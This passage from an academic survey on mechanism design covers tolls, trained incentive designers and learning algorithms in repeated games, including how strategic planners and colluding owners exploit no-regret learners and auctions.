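The social-gradient rule keeps raising the toll as long as the road is too crowded. Without a safe region, the toll reaches about 2.25 after 17 rounds, and the share on the narrow road later falls to about 20%. Vasileiou and colleagues' safeguard would prevent most of this by rejecting tolls that would leave the narrow road empty, but the designer must know roughly at what toll that happens. A designer who can measure externalities but is unsure how quickly agents adapt has a good reason to prefer the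 externality rule.

### Costs that are not convex

In a variant of this example, a bus replaces the narrow road and runs more often when more people use it. If a share y takes the bus, the trip lasts 1.5 − y hours, while driving always takes one hour. Everyone would be best off if they all took the bus, because the trip would then last half an hour. Each passenger shortens the others' trips, so under the externality rule each receives a subsidy of y.

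If everyone drives at first, the bus has no passengers who would benefit from another rider. The observed externality is zero, so the designer pays no subsidy and nobody takes the bus. Another resting point is at y = 0.25, where the subsidy makes the bus and the car equally attractive. The average travel time there is 1.06 hours, the longest of any split between the two. The argument that a resting point must be optimal fails because social cost is no longer convex. A designer who knew to try it could get people onto the bus with a temporary subsidy above half an hour.

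Agents' private costs can also make a target impossible to reach reliably with a charge. For example, a factory that earns 1 per unit and can produce up to one unit will produce the full unit when the charge is below 1 and nothing when it is above 1. If the target is half a unit, no charge makes the factory choose it reliably. With a fixed step, the social-gradient rule moves the charge back and forth across 1, and the factory alternates between full output and none. Its average output is close to the target, which may be enough for a pollutant that accumulates over a year but not for one that is dangerous in a single day.

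### Who bears the cost

The toll on the narrow road reduces average travel time from 1 hour to 0.75, but the drivers do not benefit until the designer spends the revenue. Drivers on the narrow road travel for half an hour and pay a toll worth another half hour, while those on the highway still travel for an hour. The revenue is worth 0.25 hours per driver, which equals the entire reduction in average travel time.

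A toll can leave some drivers worse off. Suppose the highway takes 1.2 hours, and an hour is worth 15 to the richer half of drivers and 5 to the poorer half. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road, and the trip takes an hour. A designer minimising the total value of travel time would put only the richer drivers on the narrow road, where the externality is then 7.5.

| Cost per driver, including any toll | Richer half | Poorer half |
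|---|---|---|
| No toll | 15 | 5 |
| Toll of 7.5 | 15 | 6 |
| Toll of 7.5, revenue shared equally | 11.25 | 2.25 |

The toll alone leaves the richer drivers exactly as well off as before but makes the poorer ones worse off by pushing them onto the slower highway. Maheshwari and colleagues' routing model cannot represent this difference, because its drivers all weigh tolls against travel time in the same way. An equal refund of 3.75 to every driver, regardless of route, makes both groups better off. Refunding only those who paid would cancel the toll.

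## Training the designer against simulated learners

The payment rules and tolls described so far come from formulas, and each formula requires a certain kind of game. When costs are not convex, as in the bus example, play can settle at a bad outcome even with tolls. A designer can instead search for good incentives by trial and error in a simulation. In an inner loop, simulated agents learn under fixed incentives. In an outer loop, a program scores the outcome, for example by the agents' welfare, then adjusts the incentives and restarts the agents.

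The designer's main difficulty is knowing which way to adjust the incentives, because they affect welfare only by changing what the agents learn, and this effect can take many rounds to appear.

### From one learning step to whole learning runs

Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, built a planner that looks one learning step ahead. It sees the agents' actions and gives each agent a reward or a punishment. If $\theta_i$ sets agent $i$'s probability of cooperating and $\Delta\theta_i$ is the agent's next change to it, welfare after that change is

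$$V(\theta+\Delta\theta) \approx V(\theta) + \sum_i \Delta\theta_i\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

The planner's payments influence $\Delta\theta_i$, so the planner can work out which payments would raise welfare after the next step.

Baumann and colleagues tried this on three games in which two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. Each agent started with a 25% probability of cooperating. The table shows the probability that both cooperate.

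| Game | No planner | After 4,000 rounds with the planner | After 4,000 more rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 54% |
| Stag Hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

The Stag Hunt was the only game in which cooperation continued after the planner stopped intervening, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium there. The figure for Chicken averages ten runs whose results varied widely. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken, so it may still have been declining.

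The planner first learned to reward cooperation. Once most rounds ended in cooperation, punishing the rare defections cost less than rewarding cooperation, so the planner switched to punishment and its payments shrank towards zero. A designer who can only pay agents cannot make this switch in the Prisoner's Dilemma and has to keep paying for cooperation. When the planner could only move money between the agents, mutual cooperation fell to 69% in the Stag Hunt, because a transfer cannot make joint cooperation more attractive to both agents.

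These results rely on the planner knowing the agents' parameters and gradients exactly. When the planner had to estimate the gradients from play, mutual cooperation reached only 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken. It still reached 96% in the Stag Hunt, but the average payment per round rose from 0.45 to 4.89.

A planner that looks only one step ahead can also reward the wrong action. In the earlier Stag Hunt, where a hare is worth 0.75, welfare changes at the rate 2p − 0.75 as one hunter hunts stag more often, where p is the partner's probability of hunting stag. If both hunters start at 0.30, this rate is negative, because a hunter who switches to stag will usually hunt alone. The planner would therefore pay them to hunt hare. This problem does not arise in Baumann and colleagues' games, where an extra cooperator never lowers welfare.

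In *Coordinating the Crowd*, Mguni, Jennings and colleagues (2019) let the simulated agents finish learning before scoring the result. Their outer loop uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials and picks the most promising incentives to try next. On a simplified map of part of London with 13 road segments, 150 trials were enough to find tolls for three segments that together reduced congestion. In another test, incentives spread 2,000 agents over an area almost exactly as the designer wanted.

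Mguni and colleagues argue that this search works because equilibria in potential games change continuously with the incentives. The Stag Hunt is a potential game, but all-Hare stops being an equilibrium once a tax on hare exceeds 0.75, and there is no other equilibrium nearby. A search can still succeed in such a game, but their argument doesn't show that it will.

In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) differentiated through the whole simulated learning run. Each step is a known calculation, so a computer can work out how a small change in the designer's behaviour alters every later step. The researchers then replaced these derivatives with evolutionary search, which requires no access to the participants' internal workings. It runs many slightly altered copies of the designer and moves the designer towards the copies that scored well.

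In twelve two-player matrix games, the trained agent was itself a player and maximised its own payoff. It matched the best fixed strategy tested in eleven games and clearly beat every fixed strategy tested in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a separate test, four participants with unequal funds decided how much to invest in a common pool, and the designer divided the proceeds to maximise their welfare. Its rule did better than dividing the proceeds equally or in proportion to contributions, and this result also held with human participants in experiments covered later.

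Evolutionary search uses a lot of simulated experience. Each of the 10,000 updates in the matrix games needed 256 copies, and each copy interacted with a participant that learned for 50 steps, for a total of 128 million learning steps per game. Collecting that much experience is practical only in simulation, so the outcome depends on how closely the simulated participants resemble the real ones.

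### When the designer does not know the learning rule

Huang and colleagues train a designer to act without knowing which learning rules the agents follow. The designer has only a list of rules they might follow, but it sees their mixed strategies in every round. The agents are Markovian, meaning they react only to current conditions.

#### When steering is possible

Suppose first that the agents use multiplicative weights with a known step size η. For a hunter who hunts stag with probability p, let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Each round adds η times Stag's current advantage over Hare to z. If the designer sets payments so that this advantage equals $c(z^* - z)$, where $z^*$ is the target and c a positive constant, then

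$$z_{t+1} - z^* = (1-\eta c)(z_t - z^*).$$

When ηc is between 0 and 1, the hunter moves steadily towards the target. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, if the run is long enough and the cap on payments high enough, the designer can bring such agents arbitrarily close to the best value of its objective from any starting point where every action has positive probability.

The target can be a mixed strategy. Suppose both hunters have drifted from their mixed equilibrium at 0.75 to 0.76. If left alone, they would keep drifting to all-Stag. With η = 0.5 and c = 0.2, the designer needs to pay each about 0.02 for hunting hare, and the payment shrinks by about a tenth each round as they return to 0.75. The designer can hold them there without recommendations because it observes every small drift in their strategies and knows how they will react to a payment.

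The theorem holds even if agents misjudge how much better one action is than another, as long as the error shrinks along with the true difference. Hunters who react to their partner's actual moves don't meet this condition at the mixed equilibrium, because one action looks much better after any single round even though the two are equally good on average.

Huang and colleagues give a sufficient condition for steering agents when the designer does not know their learning rule. Steering is possible if the designer can use the early rounds as tests that identify the rule with high probability, and if the remaining rounds are enough to steer the agents from wherever the tests have left them. If there is always a payment that would make agents respond clearly differently under any two candidate rules, the number of test rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

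#### A strategy that learns from its own run

Because the designer has only one run with the real agents, Huang and colleagues train a strategy whose payments depend on everything observed so far. Training maximises

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f\in F}\mathbb{E}_f\Big[\beta\,G(\pi_{T+1}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(\pi_t,u_t)\Big],$$

where F is the list of rules, G scores the agents' final strategies, C is the cost of payments $u_t$ when the agents play $\pi_t$, and β sets how much the outcome matters relative to the cost. After training, the strategy stays fixed. It adapts to the agents only because its payments respond to the history.

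When the list of possible rules is short, the designer can replace the full history with one probability for each rule, updated by Bayes' theorem after every round. It can then base its payments on these probabilities and the agents' current strategies.

No other strategy can improve on an exact solution's cost or outcome under one rule without making the cost or outcome worse under that rule or another on the list. If steering is possible, a large enough β also guarantees an outcome close to the best under every rule. But the formula for β gives a much larger value than the experiments needed. For two hunters, 500 rounds, one known rule and an extra shortfall of 0.01, it gives a β at least 100,000 times the payment cap. In the experiments, values of 70 and 20 were enough for the strategies trained on a single rule.

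#### Results in the Stag Hunt

The experiment used a Stag Hunt in which two hunters each receive 5 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts hare receives 4 if the other hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. The hunters' learning rate varied randomly around a mean of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the designer did not know which. Success meant that welfare was within 0.01 of its maximum after 500 rounds.

| Strategy | Success, slow learners (0.7) | Cost, slow learners | Success, fast learners (1.0) | Cost, fast learners |
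|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
| Trained only on fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Trained on both, tracks probabilities | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

A trained designer can be fragile. The strategy trained on fast learners fails in 87% of runs when the learners are only 30% slower than in training. The adaptive strategy avoids most of these failures and pays much less than the cautious strategy when the learners are fast.

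Whether that saving is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure would be. If both rules are equally likely, the adaptive strategy costs 8.3 on average, compared with 9.4 for the strategy trained on slow learners, but it fails in about 7% of runs instead of 0.5%. A designer who cares mainly about reaching the target should prepare for the slowest learners it thinks likely.

#### Longer lists of rules and limited observation

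When the list of rules is so long that tracking a probability for each is impractical, Huang and colleagues split the run into a testing phase and a steering phase. They train one strategy to tell the rules apart as quickly as possible and another to steer agents that follow the rule the first identifies.

They tested this on ten agents, and the designer benefited only if all ten chose the same action. Some agents learned more slowly once payments exceeded a threshold, which could prolong the payments. Each agent had one of three possible types, so there were 59,049 combinations. The designer identified the types almost perfectly within 30 rounds using the trained tests, but needed more than 300 using random payments. After 30 rounds of the trained tests, it did nearly as well as a designer that knew the types from the start.

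In another experiment, hunters on a grid chose their moves with neural networks that had thousands of parameters, and the designer saw only their recent moves. The hunters learned to chase hares without payments, but learned to chase the stag with the trained payments. The theorem doesn't cover this setting, because it assumes that the designer sees the strategies themselves.

### One network for many games

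The designers described so far must be retrained for every new game. In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train one network per task to handle games of different sizes, from two to sixteen actions per agent. The network takes a description of the problem as input and outputs payments, taxes or new payoffs.

The method scores the output using a second network, trained beforehand, that predicts an equilibrium of the altered game, rather than by simulating learning. Training works backwards through this solver, whose own weights stay fixed, to find how each weight in the designer's network affects the score. The designer's network treats the agents and their actions alike regardless of the order in which they are listed, which allows the same weights to be used for games of different sizes.

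A game with several equilibria needs a rule for choosing one, and the chosen equilibrium must not jump when payoffs change slightly. Thoma and colleagues use correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, allowing agents to gain up to 0.01 by deviating. They choose the equilibrium with the highest entropy, which spreads probability over joint actions as evenly as the incentives permit. There is exactly one, because any average of two such equilibria is also an equilibrium of the same type. With the 0.01 tolerance, the chosen equilibrium changes continuously with the payoffs and has a derivative almost everywhere.

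In the Stag Hunt with a hare worth 0.75, the exact correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy has both agents hunting stag 43% of the time, both hunting hare 28% of the time, and the two choosing differently 29% of the time. Its welfare is 1.5, the same as all-Hare. This equilibrium is a sensible starting point for a designer that does not want to rely on luck, but learners usually end up at all-Stag or all-Hare, so it should not be used to predict their behavior.

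Thoma and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

- **Contracts.** Two agents choose how much effort to make. The designer sees only the result, pays according to it, and wants to maximise its own profit.
- **Scheduling.** Two agents each choose a machine for their job. The designer taxes their choices so that the last machine finishes earlier.
- **Matching a target.** The designer creates payoffs whose equilibrium is as close as possible to a given pattern of play.

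They scored each design twice, once with the solver network used in training and once with an exact solver.

| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Solver network | Exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain in the designer's profit | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Scheduling: reduction in finishing time | Correlated | 0.339 | 0.096 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.211 | 0.050 |
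| Target: remaining distance, lower is better | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 |

Under the exact solver, the designs still help on average, but the improvement in scheduling shrinks by roughly three quarters. The target distances compare well with the 0.400 from a game in which all joint actions are equally likely. With correlated equilibria, the taxes made the schedule worse in 43% of the games.

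Thoma and colleagues suggest that the design network may be exploiting errors in the solver network, since training rewards any payments that lead to a good predicted outcome, even when the prediction is wrong. They propose to keep training the solver network on the games that the design network produces. The same risk exists whenever a designer trains against imperfect simulated agents, but here the damage can be measured with the exact solver.

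### Very large populations

Computing time in Thoma and colleagues' method grows with the number of joint actions, which makes the method impractical for large groups. Large groups are easier to handle if the agents are interchangeable, as when a driver cares only about how many others are on the road. A mean-field game then replaces the individual agents with the share of the population in each situation taking each action.

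*Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) proves that a design based on an infinitely large population remains nearly as good with a finite number of agents, N. If payoffs change smoothly with the crowd's behaviour, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so a hundred times as many agents reduce it tenfold. The paper proves the same rate for a type of repeated auction, even though a slightly higher bid can change who wins.

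Their algorithm simulates repeated steps of a learning rule related to multiplicative weights and differentiates through them. The derivative is reliable when choices are noisy enough to dampen the agents' influence on one another. The algorithm set congestion prices for a model beach and designed auctions that raised more revenue than the usual first-price format. But the designer has to know the game, and when there are several equilibria, the result depends on which one the simulated steps reach.

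#### Steering a crowd without knowing the game

*Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (Widmer, Huang and He, 2025) gives a method with guarantees rather than training a designer on simulated learners. It applies to populations where the designer does not initially know the agents' payoffs or how they move between states. The agents must have low regret over every stretch of rounds, because otherwise an agent with a large negative regret from earlier rounds could ignore a new target for a long time.

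The basic idea is to pay most for whatever is least common relative to the target. Suppose a designer wants half the drivers on each of two roads, but 70% take the first. If the drivers have no preferences of their own, it pays 0.4 for taking the second road and nothing for the first. In general, if μ is the current distribution and μ* the target, the payments are

$$R(\mu) = \mu^* - \mu + \lVert \mu^*-\mu\rVert_\infty \mathbf{1},$$

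where the last term raises every payment by the largest gap, so that none is negative. The population could then earn $\lVert\mu^*-\mu\rVert_2^2$ more by moving to the target. Agents with low regret cannot keep passing up that gain, so the distance has to shrink, and the payments shrink with it.

If the designer does not know how actions move agents from one situation to another, it considers every possibility that fits the data and steers towards the most promising one. The agents either do as well as hoped or produce data that corrects the mistake. The designer changes its target only when it has doubled its data on some action, so the agents have time to adapt to each target. If the agents' regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the average shortfall and the average payment shrink roughly like $T^{-1/4}$.

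Steering is much more expensive when agents already have preferences. Widmer and colleagues estimate these preferences and cancel them by topping up every action's payoff to the highest possible level. They guarantee that any cost beyond the top-ups becomes negligible per round.

In the earlier example of a narrow road and a highway, this benchmark would refund each driver's entire travel time in every round, an average of 0.75 hours. Paying only highway users a subsidy worth half an hour would achieve the same even split for an average of 0.25 hours per driver. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper ways to counter preferences may exist and leave them to future work.

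The guaranteed bound on the average shortfall also shrinks extremely slowly. For a population with ten situations, four actions and three moves per round, and an objective that changes no faster than the population's distribution, one term in the bound stays above 0.1 for more than a trillion rounds.

### Learners outside the training set

Huang and colleagues always include the true learning rule in the list used for training. In *MERMAIDE*, Banerjee, Phade and colleagues (2023) tested a trained designer on learners that were not used in its training, though with one agent at a time instead of a game. The agent chooses among ten actions for 200 rounds, and the designer can change its rewards to encourage one of them. The score is the number of rounds in which the agent chooses that action, minus a penalty for interventions.

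The designer uses a network to predict the agent's next action. The designer is trained with meta-learning, which prepares it to adapt quickly. Before each of the tests below, it had one practice run with the new agent. All the agents used UCB, an algorithm that favours actions whose rewards are still uncertain, but they differed in how much they explored.

| Designer | Score with agents that explore little | Score with agents that explore a lot |
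|---|---|---|
| Trained on agents that explore little | 154 | 87 |
| Trained on agents that explore a lot | 132 | 99 |
| No intervention | 3 | 12 |

Agents that explore a lot are harder to steer, however the designer was trained. Comparing the two designers on the same agents separates the effect of exploration from the effect of the designer being unfamiliar with the agents, which lowers performance by 22 points in one column and 12 in the other. A trained designer can therefore cope with moderate differences in how agents learn.

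The designer had much more trouble with agents that used a different algorithm from the one it trained on. Banerjee and colleagues trained a designer on UCB and tested it on agents it had not practiced with, which choose a random action with a fixed probability. It scored 103 when that probability was 10%, but only 30 at 30% and 8 at 40%. Agents at 40% scored 9 with no intervention at all. A designer trained on this kind of agent at 10% still scored 65 at 40%, so most of the failure came from training on a different algorithm. A simpler designer without meta-learning also beat the full method, scoring 68 at 30% and 28 at 40%. Meta-learning seems to help only when the new learners resemble those used in training.

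The practice run is a further advantage that is rare in real settings, because it requires a copy of the agent that the designer can reset. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) extends the predictive approach to several agents. Its designer infers hidden traits such as skill or preference from the agents' behaviour and uses them to predict how the agents will respond to incentives. The method assumes these traits stay fixed.

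Trained designers can work within much shorter horizons than methods with guarantees. For two agents and 500 rounds, the earlier payment rule for no-regret learners bounds the directness gap at about 1.2, which is almost no guarantee because the gap can never exceed 2. Huang and colleagues' designer usually reached its target within 500 rounds. Trained designers can also pursue goals and use observations for which no formula exists, such as images of a grid.

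With a guarantee, on the other hand, we know in advance which agents it covers. Zhang and colleagues prove that their incentives for games played over seasons bring play to the social optimum with probability one, and their designer learns the agents' preferences from real responses instead of a simulation. But the proof requires linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A trained designer may work when such conditions don't hold, but the only way to find out is to test it on the agents in question.

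A designer can combine the two approaches. While it runs a trained strategy, it can check how likely the observed changes in the agents' behavior are under each learning rule used in training. If none of the rules fits, it can switch to a method that doesn't depend on those rules. In the Stag Hunt, it could promise to compensate anyone who hunts stag alone, which works for every no-regret learner.

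## When agents or their owners respond strategically to the design

Promises of compensation work on every no-regret learner, but owners do not have to deploy one. An owner can deploy an agent that plans ahead, give a learning agent a false goal, or pay the other agents to behave differently. Any of these can make a design fail, even if it works on agents that only learn.

### A planner among learners

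Suppose driver 1 plans and driver 2 learns in the earlier game of chicken. If driver 1 drives on in every round, driver 2 learns to swerve, because swerving earns it 2 and crashing earns 0. Driver 1 then gets 7 per round. This is its Stackelberg value, the most it could earn by publicly committing to a strategy, possibly a mixed one, and letting the other driver respond.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) prove in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that a planner who knows the learner's payoffs can get as close as it likes to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. That value is at least the planner's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) extends the guarantee to several learners. Its benchmark is the planner's value when the learners respond to its commitment with a correlated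 equilibrium.

When the planner gains, welfare can fall or rise. In chicken, welfare is 9 when driver 1 always drives on, compared with 10.5 at the best correlated equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, a planner can move both hunters away from all-Hare by hunting stag until its partner follows. If the partner starts with a 2% probability of playing Stag and uses multiplicative weights with a step size of 0.5, that probability takes 40 rounds to reach 75%. The planner gives up a payoff of about 19 over those rounds and recovers it in about 90 more.

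In chicken, a designer can remove the planner's advantage by combining recommendations with the payment rule for pure targets. If the promised compensation is large enough for this game's payoffs, driver 2 does best to follow its recommendations whatever driver 1 does. A planner that always drives on then meets a swerving driver only three times in four and averages 5.25. Obeying would earn it the same average, plus the bonus in every round. The guarantee of Zhang and colleagues for single-move games therefore still holds when one agent is a planner that maximises its own earnings. Their proof for game trees with trajectory feedback is less robust, because there an agent's reason to comply can depend on all the others having low regret.

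#### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues show that a planner cannot earn more than its Stackelberg value in the long run if the learner has only two actions or if the two payoffs always add up to the same constant. If the learner has three actions, the planner can sometimes earn more. In this version of their example, the planner chooses the row and its payoff is listed first.

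| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The planner's Stackelberg value is 0. The planner wants the learner to play Right against Bottom, but a learner that expects Bottom more than half the time prefers Middle.

Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays the action with the highest total so far. The planner plays Top for 500 rounds, after which Left has a total of 50, Right has 0 and Middle has −500. The planner then switches to Bottom. After 50 more rounds Left loses its lead, and the learner turns to Right. Middle is the best reply to Bottom, but its total is still −450 and only catches up with Right in the last round. The planner therefore earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game.

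The learner has no regret, because it earned a total of zero and no fixed action would have earned more. Its mistake shows up only in its swap regret, which measures what it would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. It would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) attribute this kind of exploitation to the memory built into such algorithms. Deng and colleagues prove that the exploitation works on every mean-based learner, including multiplicative weights. A mean-based learner rarely plays an action whose total is clearly lower than another's.

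This trick fails against a learner whose swap regret vanishes. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) explains that such a learner keeps a separate record for the rounds in which it played each action. Once it switches to Right, its new record for Right soon shows that Middle would have been better. The planner's best long-run reply to such a learner is to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round, as *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) also notes.

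Low swap regret can take a long time to protect a learner. Hartline gives a game in which the planner's Stackelberg value is 0, but the learner loses only 0.01 per round by choosing what the planner wants. While the learner's swap regret averages 0.005 per round, the planner can still earn 0.5. Protecting learners in games with private information or several moves requires stricter conditions than low swap regret. Low swap regret can also help a planner who does not know the payoffs. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes games in which such a planner needs exponentially many rounds to find its Stackelberg strategy against a mean-based learner, but far fewer against one with no swap regret.

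### Misleading a designer that is still learning

Under a fixed payment rule, an agent that plans ahead can manipulate only the other agents. If the designer changes its incentives in response to behaviour, the agent can manipulate the designer too. Suppose the agent from the earlier example, which values A at 0.3 more than B, knows that the designer will use test payments to measure this difference and then pay it the measured amount in every round for choosing B. The agent acts as if the difference were 0.5. In each test where the payment is between 0.3 and 0.5, it gives up at most 0.2 by choosing A. Over a hundred such tests it loses at most 20, which it recovers within 100 rounds of being paid 0.5 instead of 0.3.

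Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the designer react late. Their agent discounts the future by a factor γ per round, and its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If the designer waits D rounds before using an observation, misbehaviour today can bring the agent at most

$$\gamma^D + \gamma^{D+1} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

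The agent will not give up more in the current round than it could gain later by misleading the designer. Its choices are therefore close to honest, and the designer needs a learning method that tolerates small errors. To keep the possible gain below 0.1, the designer has to wait 44 rounds before responding to a choice if the agent's discount factor γ is 0.9, and 688 rounds if γ is 0.99. No delay is long enough if the agent values the future as much as the present.

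When a seller does not know the demand but knows the agent's discount factor γ, its total loss over T rounds, compared with the best price, grows roughly like √T + 1/(1 − γ), so the agent's foresight adds an amount that does not grow with T. But the model has a single agent. If there are several, a delay hides an agent's moves from the designer's algorithm but not from the other agents, who may react at once.

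Slow tolls offer similar protection. Under the externality rule with step size β, an action that adds one unit to today's observed externality raises later tolls by one unit in total, however small β is, but a smaller β spreads the increase over more rounds. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the discounted increase is 0.69 when β is 0.25 and 0.08 when β is 0.01. The effect matters for a large factory or a fleet operator, but a single commuter barely moves the toll.

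### Misreporting goals to one's own agent

An owner can get the benefits of planning from an ordinary learning agent by misstating its payoffs. In chicken, an owner could tell its agent that a crash is worth 3 instead of 0. Driving on then looks better to the agent whatever the other driver does, so it always drives on, and an opponent that was told its true payoffs learns to swerve.

| | Owner 2 honest | Owner 2 misreports |
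|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1 honest** | 4.5, 4.5 | 2, 7 |
| **Owner 1 misreports** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The 4.5 is an average across the cases where one driver or the other swerves. The owners now face a game of chicken themselves, and if both misreport, their agents crash in every round.

Whether owners gain by lying to their agents depends on the rules of the game. Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, cite an earlier result on auctions in which the winner pays its own bid. In these auctions, standard learning agents converge to a price equal to the second-highest value, and each owner does best by giving its agent the item's true value.

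### Owners who let their agents pay each other

Kolumbus and colleagues study what happens when each owner can also set a payment policy. Before play starts, the owner decides how much its agent will pay each other agent after every possible joint action. The agents are no-regret learners and count these payments in their earnings. No outside designer contributes money.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent earns 1/3 if both defect. If only agent 1 defects, it earns 2 and agent 2 earns 0. If only agent 2 defects, it earns 1 and agent 1 earns 0. Without payments, both agents learn to defect.

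Now let owner 1 promise agent 2 a payment of 1/3 + ε for cooperating, where ε is tiny. The payment depends only on what agent 2 does, so agent 1 still does better by defecting. Against a defector, agent 2 earns 1/3 + ε by cooperating and 1/3 by defecting, so it learns to cooperate.

| Long-run play | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payments: both defect | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Owner 1 pays: only agent 1 defects | 5/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε | 2 |
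| Owner 2 pays: only agent 2 defects | 1/3 + ε | 2/3 − ε | 1 |

Both outcomes with payments are approximate equilibria of the game between the owners, and both owners are better off in either one than without payments. Nothing ensures that they reach the one with higher welfare.

Owners also stop short of the best outcome when a less efficient one earns them more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier sections, each agent earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Owner 1 can have its own agent defect and pay agent 2 just over 1 to cooperate. This raises welfare from 2 to 5 and leaves owner 1 with almost 4. Mutual cooperation would raise welfare to 6, but owner 1 would have to pay agent 2 the 2 it could gain by defecting. Owner 1 would then keep only 1, the same as under mutual defection.

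Kolumbus and colleagues generalize this. An owner profits from moving play to a given outcome exactly when the rise in welfare exceeds the total that must be promised to the other agents. The amount promised to each is the most it could earn by deviating from the new outcome, minus what it earns now. In this example, the rise in welfare and the total promised both equal 4.

If the outcome with the highest welfare is already an equilibrium but play would otherwise settle on lower welfare, at least one owner always gains by inducing the better outcome. In the Stag Hunt, one agent's owner can promise to compensate the other agent if it hunts stag alone, and make its own agent pay a large sum whenever it hunts hare. Neither payment is due once both agents hunt stag, so the owner achieves what the designer wanted at almost no cost.

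With only two owners, payments never leave either of them worse off at an equilibrium than if nobody paid. An owner who was worse off could restore the original game by returning every payment it received and making none of its own. The argument fails with a third party, who may lose from a deal and be unable to cancel it.

### The same payments in an auction

In an auction, the seller is that third party. Suppose one item is for sale in each round, and two bidders value it at 1 and 0.5. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their values, the seller receives 0.5.

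Kolumbus and colleagues construct a payment policy for the first bidder's owner. Under this policy, the first agent pays the second a tiny amount for bidding zero and must pay a very large sum if it ever bids anything other than 1. The first agent therefore learns always to bid 1. The second agent cannot profit by outbidding it, so it learns to bid zero and collect the tiny payment. The first agent then wins every round at a price of zero.

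This works for any number of bidders and any kind of no-regret agent, as long as the top two values differ. The owners' policies form an approximate equilibrium, and the seller's average revenue approaches zero. Other equilibria may exist, but not paying is never an equilibrium.

Collusion is harder to sustain in a first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid. If the second agent bids zero, the first gains by lowering its bid, but the second can then gain by outbidding it. Kolumbus and colleagues analyse a policy that pays the second agent half its value, here 0.25, whenever it bids zero. Under this policy, mean-based agents mix over bids between 0 and 0.25.

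| First-price auction, values 1 and 0.5 | No payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| First owner | 0.5 | 0.563 |
| Second owner | 0 | 0.25 |
| Seller | 0.5 | 0.098 |
| Total | 1 | 0.910 |

The second bidder now wins about 18% of rounds even though it values the item less, which explains the lost 9%. No other ratio of values makes the loss noticeably larger. Simulations of 100,000 auctions with multiplicative-weights agents closely matched the predicted bids and win rates.

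In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the auction, an agent's action harms the other agent, and payments let the owners agree to reduce that harm. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agreement raises welfare because nobody else is affected. In the auction, however, the extra money that bidders make each other pay by bidding higher goes to the seller. If welfare includes the seller, the second-price agreement doesn't change it, because the same bidder still wins and money only moves from the seller to the first bidder's owner. A designer who cares about total welfare could accept that, but one who needs the revenue, or who uses prices to limit pollution or congestion, could not.

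Payments between agents can also help them exploit the designer's promises. Under the scheme with a growing cap, the designer promises 40 to a compliant hunter whose partner deviates, which already tempts two agents with a common owner to have one of them deviate. Side payments make this possible for separate owners too. One owner could pay the other's agent slightly more than the 1.05 it loses by hunting hare, and keep almost 39 per round. Under the simple rule, this deal would gain them nothing in the Stag Hunt, because a hunter earns 1 + α whether or not its partner complies. A designer who suspects side payments should therefore promise no more than the loss it has to cover.

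Regulators have to see colluding bidders' payments as well as check their algorithms. Hartline reviews a proposal to test from market data whether a seller's pricing algorithm has low swap regret, which would rule out algorithms that keep prices high by threatening rivals. But the collusive bidders above have no regret once their payments count as earnings.

### Making honest reports pay over time

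A designer who needs private information can ask for it and set payments that make lying unprofitable. Repetition complicates this, because an agent can adapt its lies to everything it has seen. *Incentive Compatibility in Two-Stage Repeated Stochastic Games* (Satchidanandan and Dahleh, 2022) addresses this problem for electricity markets in which factories offer to cut their consumption. One day ahead, a factory knows only how likely its cost of cutting is to be high or low. It learns the actual cost on the day, after the grid operator has scheduled some of the supply.

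At the start, each factory reports the probabilities. It then pays the amount by which its presence lowers everyone else's expected welfare. This payment, called the VCG payment, leaves the factory with exactly the welfare its participation adds, so the factory benefits when the operator plans with the right probabilities.

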